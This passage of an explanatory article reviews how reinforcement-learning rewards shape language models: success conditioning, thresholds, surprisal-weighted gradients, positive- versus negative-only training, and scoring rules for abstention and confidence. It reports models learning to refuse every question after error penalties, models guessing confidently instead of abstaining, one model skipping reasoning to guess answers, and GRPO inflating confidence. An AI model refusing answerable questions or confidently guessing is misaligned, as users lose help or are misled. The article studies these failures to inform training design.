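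Russo explains this caution by comparing success conditioning with trust-region methods, which look for the best improvement available without moving the policy too far in one update. He proves that success conditioning solves a problem of this type, with distance measured by the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(new ‖ old) = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

Dividing by the old probability makes the same increase count for more when the action was rare. Raising an action from 1% to 11% adds 1 to this sum, while raising one from 50% to 60% adds only 0.02. In a single decision, success conditioning finds the largest improvement possible within a distance equal to the action-influence, and the new policy lies at exactly that distance. With several decisions, the same result holds for a first-order estimate of the improvement, which ignores that the new policy will visit different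 states. The distance limit is then a sum over states, weighted by how often successful episodes visit them.

Trainers can measure how far the policy has moved by comparing the two models' probabilities on successful episodes, without running or scoring new ones. A small change means that the policy has improved very little.

Both results can be true because Paster and colleagues ask whether the new policy will reliably reach its goal, whereas Russo asks whether it will do so more often than the old policy. Even in the gambling environment, conditioning raised the chance of earning exactly 1 from 50% to 83%. It also raised the mean return from about −2.2 to −0.17, still a loss, assuming that the other gamble averages −5, the lowest level of performance that ESPER reproduced. Similarly, return conditioning's 57% in the game 2048, where the reward is itself a success signal, shows that other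 methods did better, not that conditioning made play worse.

### How a threshold lets luck back in

Russo's guarantee covers only the event that the trainer defines as success. In the opening bet of the previous section, a safe action pays 1 and a gamble pays +3 or −3. Suppose the agent picks each action half the time and the trainer keeps only the episodes that reach 3, all of which are gambles. An agent that imitates these episodes always gambles. Its success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, consistent with the theorem, but its mean payoff falls from 0.2 to −0.6.

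Trainers often create this problem when they convert a graded return into a yes-or-no label. A common method is return thresholding, which counts an episode as successful if its return exceeds a cut-off. Keeping the top few per cent of episodes works in much the same way.

Russo describes an alternative that is faithful to the designer's objective. The designer scales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its scaled return, so an episode with a scaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being labelled a success. The success rate then equals the mean scaled return, so the guarantee applies to what the designer cares about. In the opening bet, the safe action would be labelled a success 67% of the time and the gamble 40%, so conditioning on success would shift the policy towards the safe action.

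Faithful labels can make learning slow, however, because they often leave little difference between actions. Russo derives an exact formula for how a threshold compares in a given state:

gain with threshold / gain with faithful labels = √(influence with threshold / influence with faithful labels) × correlation

The correlation is between the two measures of how good each action is. A threshold helps if it separates the actions more sharply and still ranks them in roughly the right order. If the correlation is negative, the update makes the policy worse.

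In one example, an agent chooses among 100 arms with payoffs between 0 and 1, and its old policy picks uniformly. One arm averages 0.9 and rarely strays far from it. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payoffs tend to fall near 0 or near 1. With a success threshold of 0.7, the good arm passes 99% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 37%, so imitating only the episodes that pass makes the policy choose the good arm more often. With a threshold of 0.98, the good arm passes about 5% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 9%. The policy then moves away from the best arm, because the volatile arms produce near-perfect scores more often.

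Imitating only episodes that clear a high cut-off favors behavior with variable returns as well as behavior that is good on average. This risk is greatest in random environments, so it matters less for a language model whose answers are graded by a fixed checker.

### When an update favours surprising wins

Policy-gradient methods are closely related to success conditioning. Russo shows that if a trainer collects fresh episodes after every small step, imitating the successes moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as the policy gradient on the success rate. Ordinary policy gradients can use a graded return without a threshold, which avoids the problem above. But some newer variants reintroduce that problem by giving extra weight to surprising successes.

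Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, studies one of these variants, the delightful policy gradient. This method scores each sample by its "delight", the advantage multiplied by the surprisal. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the action's probability, so it is large for rare actions. The method multiplies each update by a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with delight, so a rare success gets nearly full weight and a rare failure gets almost none.

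This works well when rewards are reliable. Osband tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by having a small network guess each digit and learn from the reward. A version that kept only the 3% of samples with the most delight learned faster than an ordinary policy gradient. It learned faster because a rare success reveals the right answer, while a failure rules out only one of many wrong ones.

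Osband illustrates the weakness with a choice between a safe arm that always pays $1 and a slot machine that pays $50 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, an average of 50 cents. If the policy plays the slot machine 1% of the time, its average payout, used as the baseline, is about $1, so a win has an advantage of about +49 and a loss about −1. The ordinary policy gradient averages these to about −0.5 and teaches the policy to play the slot machine less. Under the delight weighting, a win keeps almost all its weight and a loss only about 1%, so the average becomes about +0.48 and the policy learns to play the slot machine more. This is the same error as counting losses as zero, except that here the reward is accurate and the learning rule nearly ignores the losses.

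The surprisal makes the problem worse as the policy improves, because each accidental win counts for more the more rarely the agent plays. The surprisal is 4.6 when the probability of playing is 1%, and 9.2 when it is 0.01%.

Osband's Proposition 3 describes when a worse action will look like a breakthrough. It compares a safe arm with a worse arm whose payoff is normally distributed, with a mean lower by Δ and a standard deviation of σ. If σ is much smaller than Δ, the worse arm almost never pays more than the safe arm. If σ is much larger, a constant fraction of its pulls look like breakthroughs. When σ is ten times Δ, the normally distributed payoff beats the safe arm's about 46% of the time. The slot machine has the same ratio but wins only once in a hundred pulls, so its false breakthroughs are rare and very large. A score based only on a single sample's reward and probability cannot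 distinguish a lucky draw from a real discovery, so an agent has to try the action again to find out.

To test the prediction, Osband added random noise to the MNIST reward whenever the network guessed 0, whatever the true digit. The delightful policy gradient beat the ordinary one when the noise had a standard deviation below 1, but it collapsed abruptly near 1, whereas the ordinary method declined gradually. When all ten guesses had equally noisy rewards, the two methods declined together. The collapse therefore depends on one action being much noisier than the others. This was one small experiment with artificial noise, but a checker that occasionally accepts one kind of wrong answer could plausibly have a similar effect.

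### What the failed episodes contribute

Discarding failures can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split RLVR into positive-only training, where the model learns only from its correct answers, and negative-only training, where it only lowers the probability of its wrong ones. They trained on the 7,500 competition-style problems of MATH, with eight attempts at each. The table gives pass@k, the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in k attempts.

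| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with positive updates scaled to a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Positive-only training improved accuracy on the first attempt, but it did worse than the untrained model on MATH when both had four or more attempts. Negative-only training improved first-attempt accuracy about as much and did no worse than the untrained model with 256 attempts. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less informative because AIME has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

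Zhu and colleagues explain the gap by how each kind of update changes token probabilities. Raising the probability of a token in a correct answer lowers the probability of every alternative, including tokens that would begin a different correct solution. Lowering the probability of a token in a wrong answer raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model can still produce other solutions. Negative-only updates also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell rapidly during training with positive-only updates but stayed close to its starting level with negative-only updates.

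This explanation depends on the updates using a limited number of samples. Positive-only training maximises the total probability of correct answers, and negative-only training minimises the total probability of wrong ones. These totals add up to 1, so with unlimited samples and very small steps the two kinds of training would produce the same updates. Exact success conditioning would also not by itself favour one of two equally reliable methods. But suppose a model uses two such methods equally often, and each round resets their proportions to match those in eight sampled successes. One method will usually appear more often by chance, and the next round starts from the skewed proportions. After ten rounds, the average probability that two of the model's answers use different methods falls from 50% to 13%. Real training takes smaller steps, but the same drift may explain part of the loss.

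Diversity can also fall for reasons other than discarding failures. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) find that many policy-gradient methods reduce entropy during training, and that even numerical precision affects the outcome. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) recounts an ongoing disagreement about whether RLVR in general makes models perform worse than they did before it, when both versions get many attempts.

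Later studies support the finding about entropy more firmly than the finding about accuracy. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics and logic puzzles. Negative-only training worked mainly on tasks where the model could already find correct answers in repeated attempts. It failed on unfamiliar tasks, where standard training on both correct and incorrect samples could still succeed. This fits the token-level explanation, because making wrong answers less likely only helps if the model already gives some probability to right ones. Negative-only training did help to stabilise entropy across settings. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in open-ended question answering, where positive-only training made answers shorter and less varied and negative-only training made them longer.

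Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found the same effect on entropy. On the mathematics model closest to Zhu's, negative-only training only matched standard training at 32 attempts. On a model already trained to reason at length, training with only positive or only negative updates damaged its reasoning. When they used both, giving positive updates half the weight of negative ones produced the best results on held-out problems, whereas Zhu and colleagues had given them a tenth.

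Negative-only and positive-only training both failed on a third model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Negative-only training kept moving probability away from the model's likely tokens without specifying where it should go, and the output eventually degenerated into garbled text. Under positive-only training, the reward dropped sharply and then recovered, but Tang and colleagues found that the model had stopped reasoning step by step and learned to guess the answer directly.

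## Why right-or-wrong scoring teaches language models to guess

Suppose a language model earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

p − λ(1 − p)

This beats the zero for abstaining when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is the earlier formula for when an attempt is worthwhile, with success scoring 1, failure −λ and the safe option 0. It is often called Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied recognition systems that can reject unclear inputs.

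| Penalty λ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any answer with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. On a four-option multiple-choice exam that gives one point for a right answer and deducts a third of a point for a wrong one, answering scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 25%, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

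A designer can get the same thresholds without negative scores by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t = λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

### Benchmarks that give nothing for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models set λ to zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

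Only one of the ten influential benchmarks examined, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. The ten were drawn from two leaderboards that combine existing tests, plus two benchmarks with leaderboards of their own. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real user requests. Even there, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 out of 10 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

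Developers use accuracy scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a technique that reduces errors can appear to make a model worse if it also reduces accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

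### Stating the penalty in the question

The right penalty for a wrong answer varies, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" evaluations, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. The rule might give 75% credit for abstaining, or it might give credit only for correct answers, with an instruction to make a best guess.

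When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the second kind of instruction, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Its error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. If it kept its earlier answers, only about one in eleven of its extra guesses was right. Such guesses raise the score when errors carry no penalty, but would lower it if each error lost a point.

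The main experiment tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores per question without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Rule not stated, λ = 0 | Rule not stated, λ = 1 | Rule stated, λ = 0 | Rule stated, λ = 1 |
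|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's ordinary accuracy but raises every model's score under a penalty of 1, whether or not the question states the rule, so most of the benefit comes from the penalty itself. Stating the rule lets the models adjust. Even without the safeguard, GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question states the rule.

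Abstaining is pointless under a stated rule with no penalty, so for that column the researchers replaced the safeguard with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column therefore don't show that the original safeguard improves accuracy.

With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

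### Errors that begin before any reward

Some hallucinations originate instead in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of existing text and nobody scores its answers as right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage can produce errors even if the text contains no falsehoods.

Their proof compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are falsehoods drawn uniformly at random. The language model can serve as the judge if it accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. Each falsehood appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model writes any falsehood that it wrongly accepts at least twice as often as the test presents it. After also accounting for true statements that the judge rejects, Kalai and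 colleagues obtain

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all the statements it accepts and the probability that the training distribution gives to them. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone the training text never mentions, and the text always gives a date instead of admitting ignorance. With one true date and 364 false ones, no judge can beat a 50% error rate on the test. For a model with δ = 0, the formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, the same as a blind guess.

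Another theorem covers arbitrary facts, which follow no learnable pattern. It builds on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not consider prompts or abstention.

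These theorems don't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated to the training text, and later training can move a model partway toward that behavior. The theorems also don't determine how many errors later training will remove, which depends partly on whether that training rewards abstaining.

### From an incentive to a cause

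The claim about evaluations is an argument about incentives. Its proof shows only that abstaining is never the best way to maximise a score under right-or-wrong grading. A benchmark score does not itself change a model's parameters, and the SimpleQA experiment prompted already trained models without retraining them.

The 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, stated that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing. The *Nature* version says more cautiously that these procedures "inadvertently reward unwarranted guessing". OpenAI's 2025 summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

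Other rewards could also teach a model to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one. A reward model trained on their judgements may then score a fabrication above an admission of ignorance, even without an accuracy benchmark. Showing that right-or-wrong scoring causes a particular model's errors would require training copies of it on the same questions with different scores for abstaining.

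A training reward that is itself right-or-wrong teaches guessing more directly. Suppose a model attempts one problem sixteen times, with two right answers, six wrong ones and eight abstentions. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.125. Without dividing by the standard deviation, each right answer then has an advantage of +0.875, and each wrong answer or abstention has −0.125. The eight answers have an average advantage of +0.125, so training makes abstention less likely on this problem. A problem that the model never solves produces no update, so the model learns to guess from problems that it sometimes solves, but the habit can spread to the rest.

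In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems with a necessary fact missing. Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

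In a second version, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for saying "I don't know" to those. The table compares the two versions after training.

| Model | Unanswerable problems refused, standard → mixed | Accuracy on MATH-500, standard → mixed | Accuracy on AMC 2023, standard → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
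| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

Refusal rates recovered in three of the four models, but the smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Accuracy fell slightly on MATH-500 and by as much as ten percentage points on AMC 2023, a test of only 40 problems from an American competition.

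This is fairly strong evidence that correctness-only training can make a model less willing to abstain, but weaker evidence about why, because the mixed version changed the questions as well as the reward. With the mixed version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but Shi and colleagues tested accuracy only on mathematics, so the model may also have refused factual questions it could have answered. They also checked a sample of the unanswerable problems written by the model that produced their training data and found that about 13% were faulty, so training may sometimes have rewarded the wrong refusal.

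TruthRL and RLCR, covered in the next section, change the reward itself, although too strong a penalty can make a model abstain from everything.

### How GRPO turns honest forecasts into overconfident ones

A model can also become overconfident even when its reward favours honest forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast events with random outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so if an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% earns the highest average reward.

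GRPO nevertheless pushed forecasts to the extremes. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own fixed chance of a "yes", it forecast 1% for every category where that chance was below one half and 99% for every category where it was above. PPO and RLOO, a method that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, learned forecasts close to the true chances. So did GRPO once the researchers stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation.

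The division causes the trouble because all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a group contains forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%. The standard deviation of the three rewards is 0.12 if the event happens and 0.28 if it does not, because the logarithm penalizes misplaced confidence heavily.

| Forecast | Reward minus group mean, event happens | Reward minus group mean, event does not happen | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
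|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.147 | +0.327 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | +0.007 | +0.039 | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 80% | +0.140 | −0.366 | −0.012 | +0.45 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the honest forecast has the highest average advantage. Division multiplies the differences by about 8.5 when the event happens but by 3.5 when it does not. This removes much of the extra penalty for overconfidence, so a forecast of 80% gets the highest average advantage instead. As training moves the forecasts upwards, the two standard deviations grow further apart and the bias gets stronger. Bereket and Leskovec prove that without the division, the expected advantage in a group of G answers is (G − 1)/G times the true advantage, which leaves the ranking of forecasts unchanged.

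They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on data from real gene-editing experiments. The model had to forecast whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell. They measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten bands and averaging the gap between the forecasts and how often the effect occurred.

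| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here counts a forecast as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%, so it shows almost none of the overconfidence. The simulation isolates the cause well, because removing one term from the formula removes the overconfidence. The evidence from language models is narrower, since it comes from one small model and one task. The researchers also evaluated both versions at the point in training where the undivided version did best, although ordinary GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall early on. Stopping ordinary GRPO sooner might have reduced the gap.

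### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, is an independent test of factual knowledge. It gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then scales the average to a range of −100 to 100. This is the λ = 1 rule, with a confidence threshold of 50%.

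Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. On accuracy alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 68%. If partly correct answers count as zero, these figures imply that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 10% without a full answer.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and mostly abstains on the remaining 37%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate works out to roughly 70%. It therefore answers more questions correctly but guesses much more often when it lacks the correct answer. Claude Fable 5.1 would rank above Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty per error were less than about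 half a point, and below it if the penalty were larger.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the test, was 1%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, achieved it. This rate means that the model seldom guessed wrongly when it lacked an answer, but it does not measure how many answers the model knew.

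The best net score on the earlier version rose from 4.8 at launch in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with those on the earlier version. The rise could come from models knowing more, abstaining more or both, so net scores alone can't separate the effect of a changed reward from that of better knowledge.

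## Penalising errors and rewarding accurate confidence

A trainer can remove the incentive to guess in two ways. The reward can be higher for an abstention than for an error, so that saying "I don't know" has a higher expected reward than guessing when the model is probably wrong. Alternatively, the model can answer every question and state the probability that its answer is correct, with the reward depending partly on how well calibrated that probability is. Whoever deploys the model then decides how high the stated probability must be for users to see the answer.

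### A separate reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the λ = 1 rule, with its 50% threshold. The paper compared this scheme with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

Suppose GRPO samples two responses to a question, an abstention and a fabrication. The binary reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. A three-valued reward gives them 0 and −1, which makes the advantages +1 and −1, so training favours the abstention. If a group contains two correct answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the average score is 0.25, so the abstention is below average and training discourages it. Wei and colleagues saw both effects, with abstentions becoming more common in groups with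 no correct answer and less common in groups with at least one.

They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. A larger language model judged the answers. The table gives percentages of CRAG test questions, first for the binary reward and then for the three-valued reward.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with documents | 60.3 → 56.6 | 39.5 → 19.4 | 0.2 → 24.0 |
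| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without | 42.8 → 38.7 | 57.2 → 16.3 | 0.0 → 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with documents | 53.7 → 50.4 | 45.3 → 17.3 | 1.0 → 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without | 35.3 → 24.9 | 64.5 → 8.7 | 0.2 → 66.4 |

The models avoided between five and ten wrong answers for each correct answer they lost. This is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. The two versions of each model differ only in their reward, so this comparison is more direct evidence about the effect of scoring than the experiment by Shi and colleagues, which also changed the training questions.

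The score for abstaining also sets how confident a model should be before it answers. Wei and colleagues tested scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 on the Llama model with documents, which set the threshold for answering at 25%, 50% and 75%. The model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, and its error rate fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. Its share of correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%, with most of the drop at the highest threshold.

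Wei and colleagues also tested a more elaborate reward. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if all of them were wrong. They then gave +1 for abstaining on those questions. This reduced errors under the binary reward but brought no overall gain under the three-valued one. They suggest that the labels go out of date as the model learns.

### How a penalty can teach a model to refuse everything

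In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that training with a harsher penalty can drive a model towards refusing every question, including those it answers well. The paper is a preprint from August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

The analysis treats the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. The model answers with probability a, which is a logistic function of a number v, so a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns m = p − λ(1 − p) on average. Trainers often add an anchor, which is a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual anchor is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then changes v in proportion to

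a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the original model's value. The first term in the brackets is the push from the reward, and the second is the anchor's pull back towards v₀. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. A model that hardly ever answers therefore gets almost no signal from the reward and almost no pull from the anchor.

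This would do little harm if each question had its own gate, because questions worth answering would have a positive m and their gates would open. In a real model, however, the questions share parameters. In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, the penalty λ is 4.5, so Chow's threshold is 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. The model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points per question on the easier half and loses 3.4 on the harder half, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. Early updates therefore reduce the model's general tendency to answer, and it stops answering the easier questions too.

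The mean reward rises during this collapse, from well below zero towards zero, so the reward curve alone would suggest steady improvement. The remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. In the most favourable version of the simulation, the trained policy answered no questions and earned no points, whereas the best policy answers 46.9% of questions and earns 0.199 points per question.

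The KL penalty is too small to stop the model from learning to refuse every question. If a model starts by answering 88% of questions, refusing all of them gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12) = 2.12 nats. Even with β = 0.05, the top of the usual range, the penalty is 0.11 points per question, far less than the model loses by answering. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the chance of answering approached zero.

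The proof of collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every training question loses points on average.
- The questions share a gate that distinguishes them only through a signal with a limited range, such as a confidence between 0 and 1.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

If any one of the three is missing, the collapse does not occur in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse. Even with all three, refusal is not strictly permanent. The gate can eventually learn to separate easy questions from hard ones, but this takes exponentially long because the signal is bounded, so the gate's weight on it must first grow large.

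### The collapse in real language models

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions from two public datasets. They limited the first token to two options, one that starts an answer and one that refuses, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They tracked this probability on 500 held-out questions that the model usually answers correctly. Within ten training steps, the median fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so training had not erased the answers.

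Matching control runs omitted the reward updates from the hard questions and were otherwise identical. Their median stayed at 1.000, which isolates the hard questions as the cause of the collapse. At the end of a collapsed run, the norm of the reward gradient was zero, compared with 108 in the control, and that of the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. Its chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. Few trainers would wait that long, especially if the reward seemed to have levelled off.

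GRPO adds a separate problem, because dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores can cancel the size of the penalty. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains one answer and 15 abstentions, which score zero. The standard deviation is then proportional to the size of the answer's score, so the answer's advantage is +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1, 4.5 or 100. The effective penalty is therefore always 1, and the threshold for answering moves to 1/2. With λ = 4.5, an answer that is 60% likely to be right scores −1.2 on average, but its average advantage is +0.77, so training makes the model more likely to give it.

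This substitution occurs when answers are rarer than about one per group. When they are more common, the intended penalty lowers the answer rate again. For questions with a chance of success between 0.50 and 0.82, the answer rate therefore settles at a level that depends on the group size. Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by calculating over every possible group and by training a four-parameter gate on a frozen model. Their full-model runs used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the effect remains untested in full GRPO training.

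TruthRL used GRPO with an error penalty and did not collapse. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty was already 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing. They add that curated questions, or questions with supporting documents, may be easy enough that a model doesn't lose points by answering all of them.

That second explanation doesn't clearly apply to Qwen without documents. The binary-trained version answered nearly every CRAG test question and got 35% right, so answering everything would have lost points even with a penalty of 1. Yet the TruthRL version still answered about a third of the questions. If the training questions were similarly hard, something else must have prevented the collapse. It may be that TruthRL's models refuse in free text, whereas Che and colleagues tested only a forced choice at the first token. Che and colleagues also built their training mixture so that answering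 everything would lose points. Their experiments show that the collapse can happen, but provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Che and colleagues' remedy is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the deployer sets a cut-off below which the answer becomes "I don't know". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already developed a reward of this kind, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

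reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model writes after its answer. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10% confidence.

If an answer is right with probability p, its average reward is

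p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the best confidence to report is the true chance of being right. With that confidence the model earns p² on average, which grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both results in a single theorem. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score but earns nothing overall, while an attempt with a 30% chance of success, reported with 30% confidence, earns an average of 0.09.

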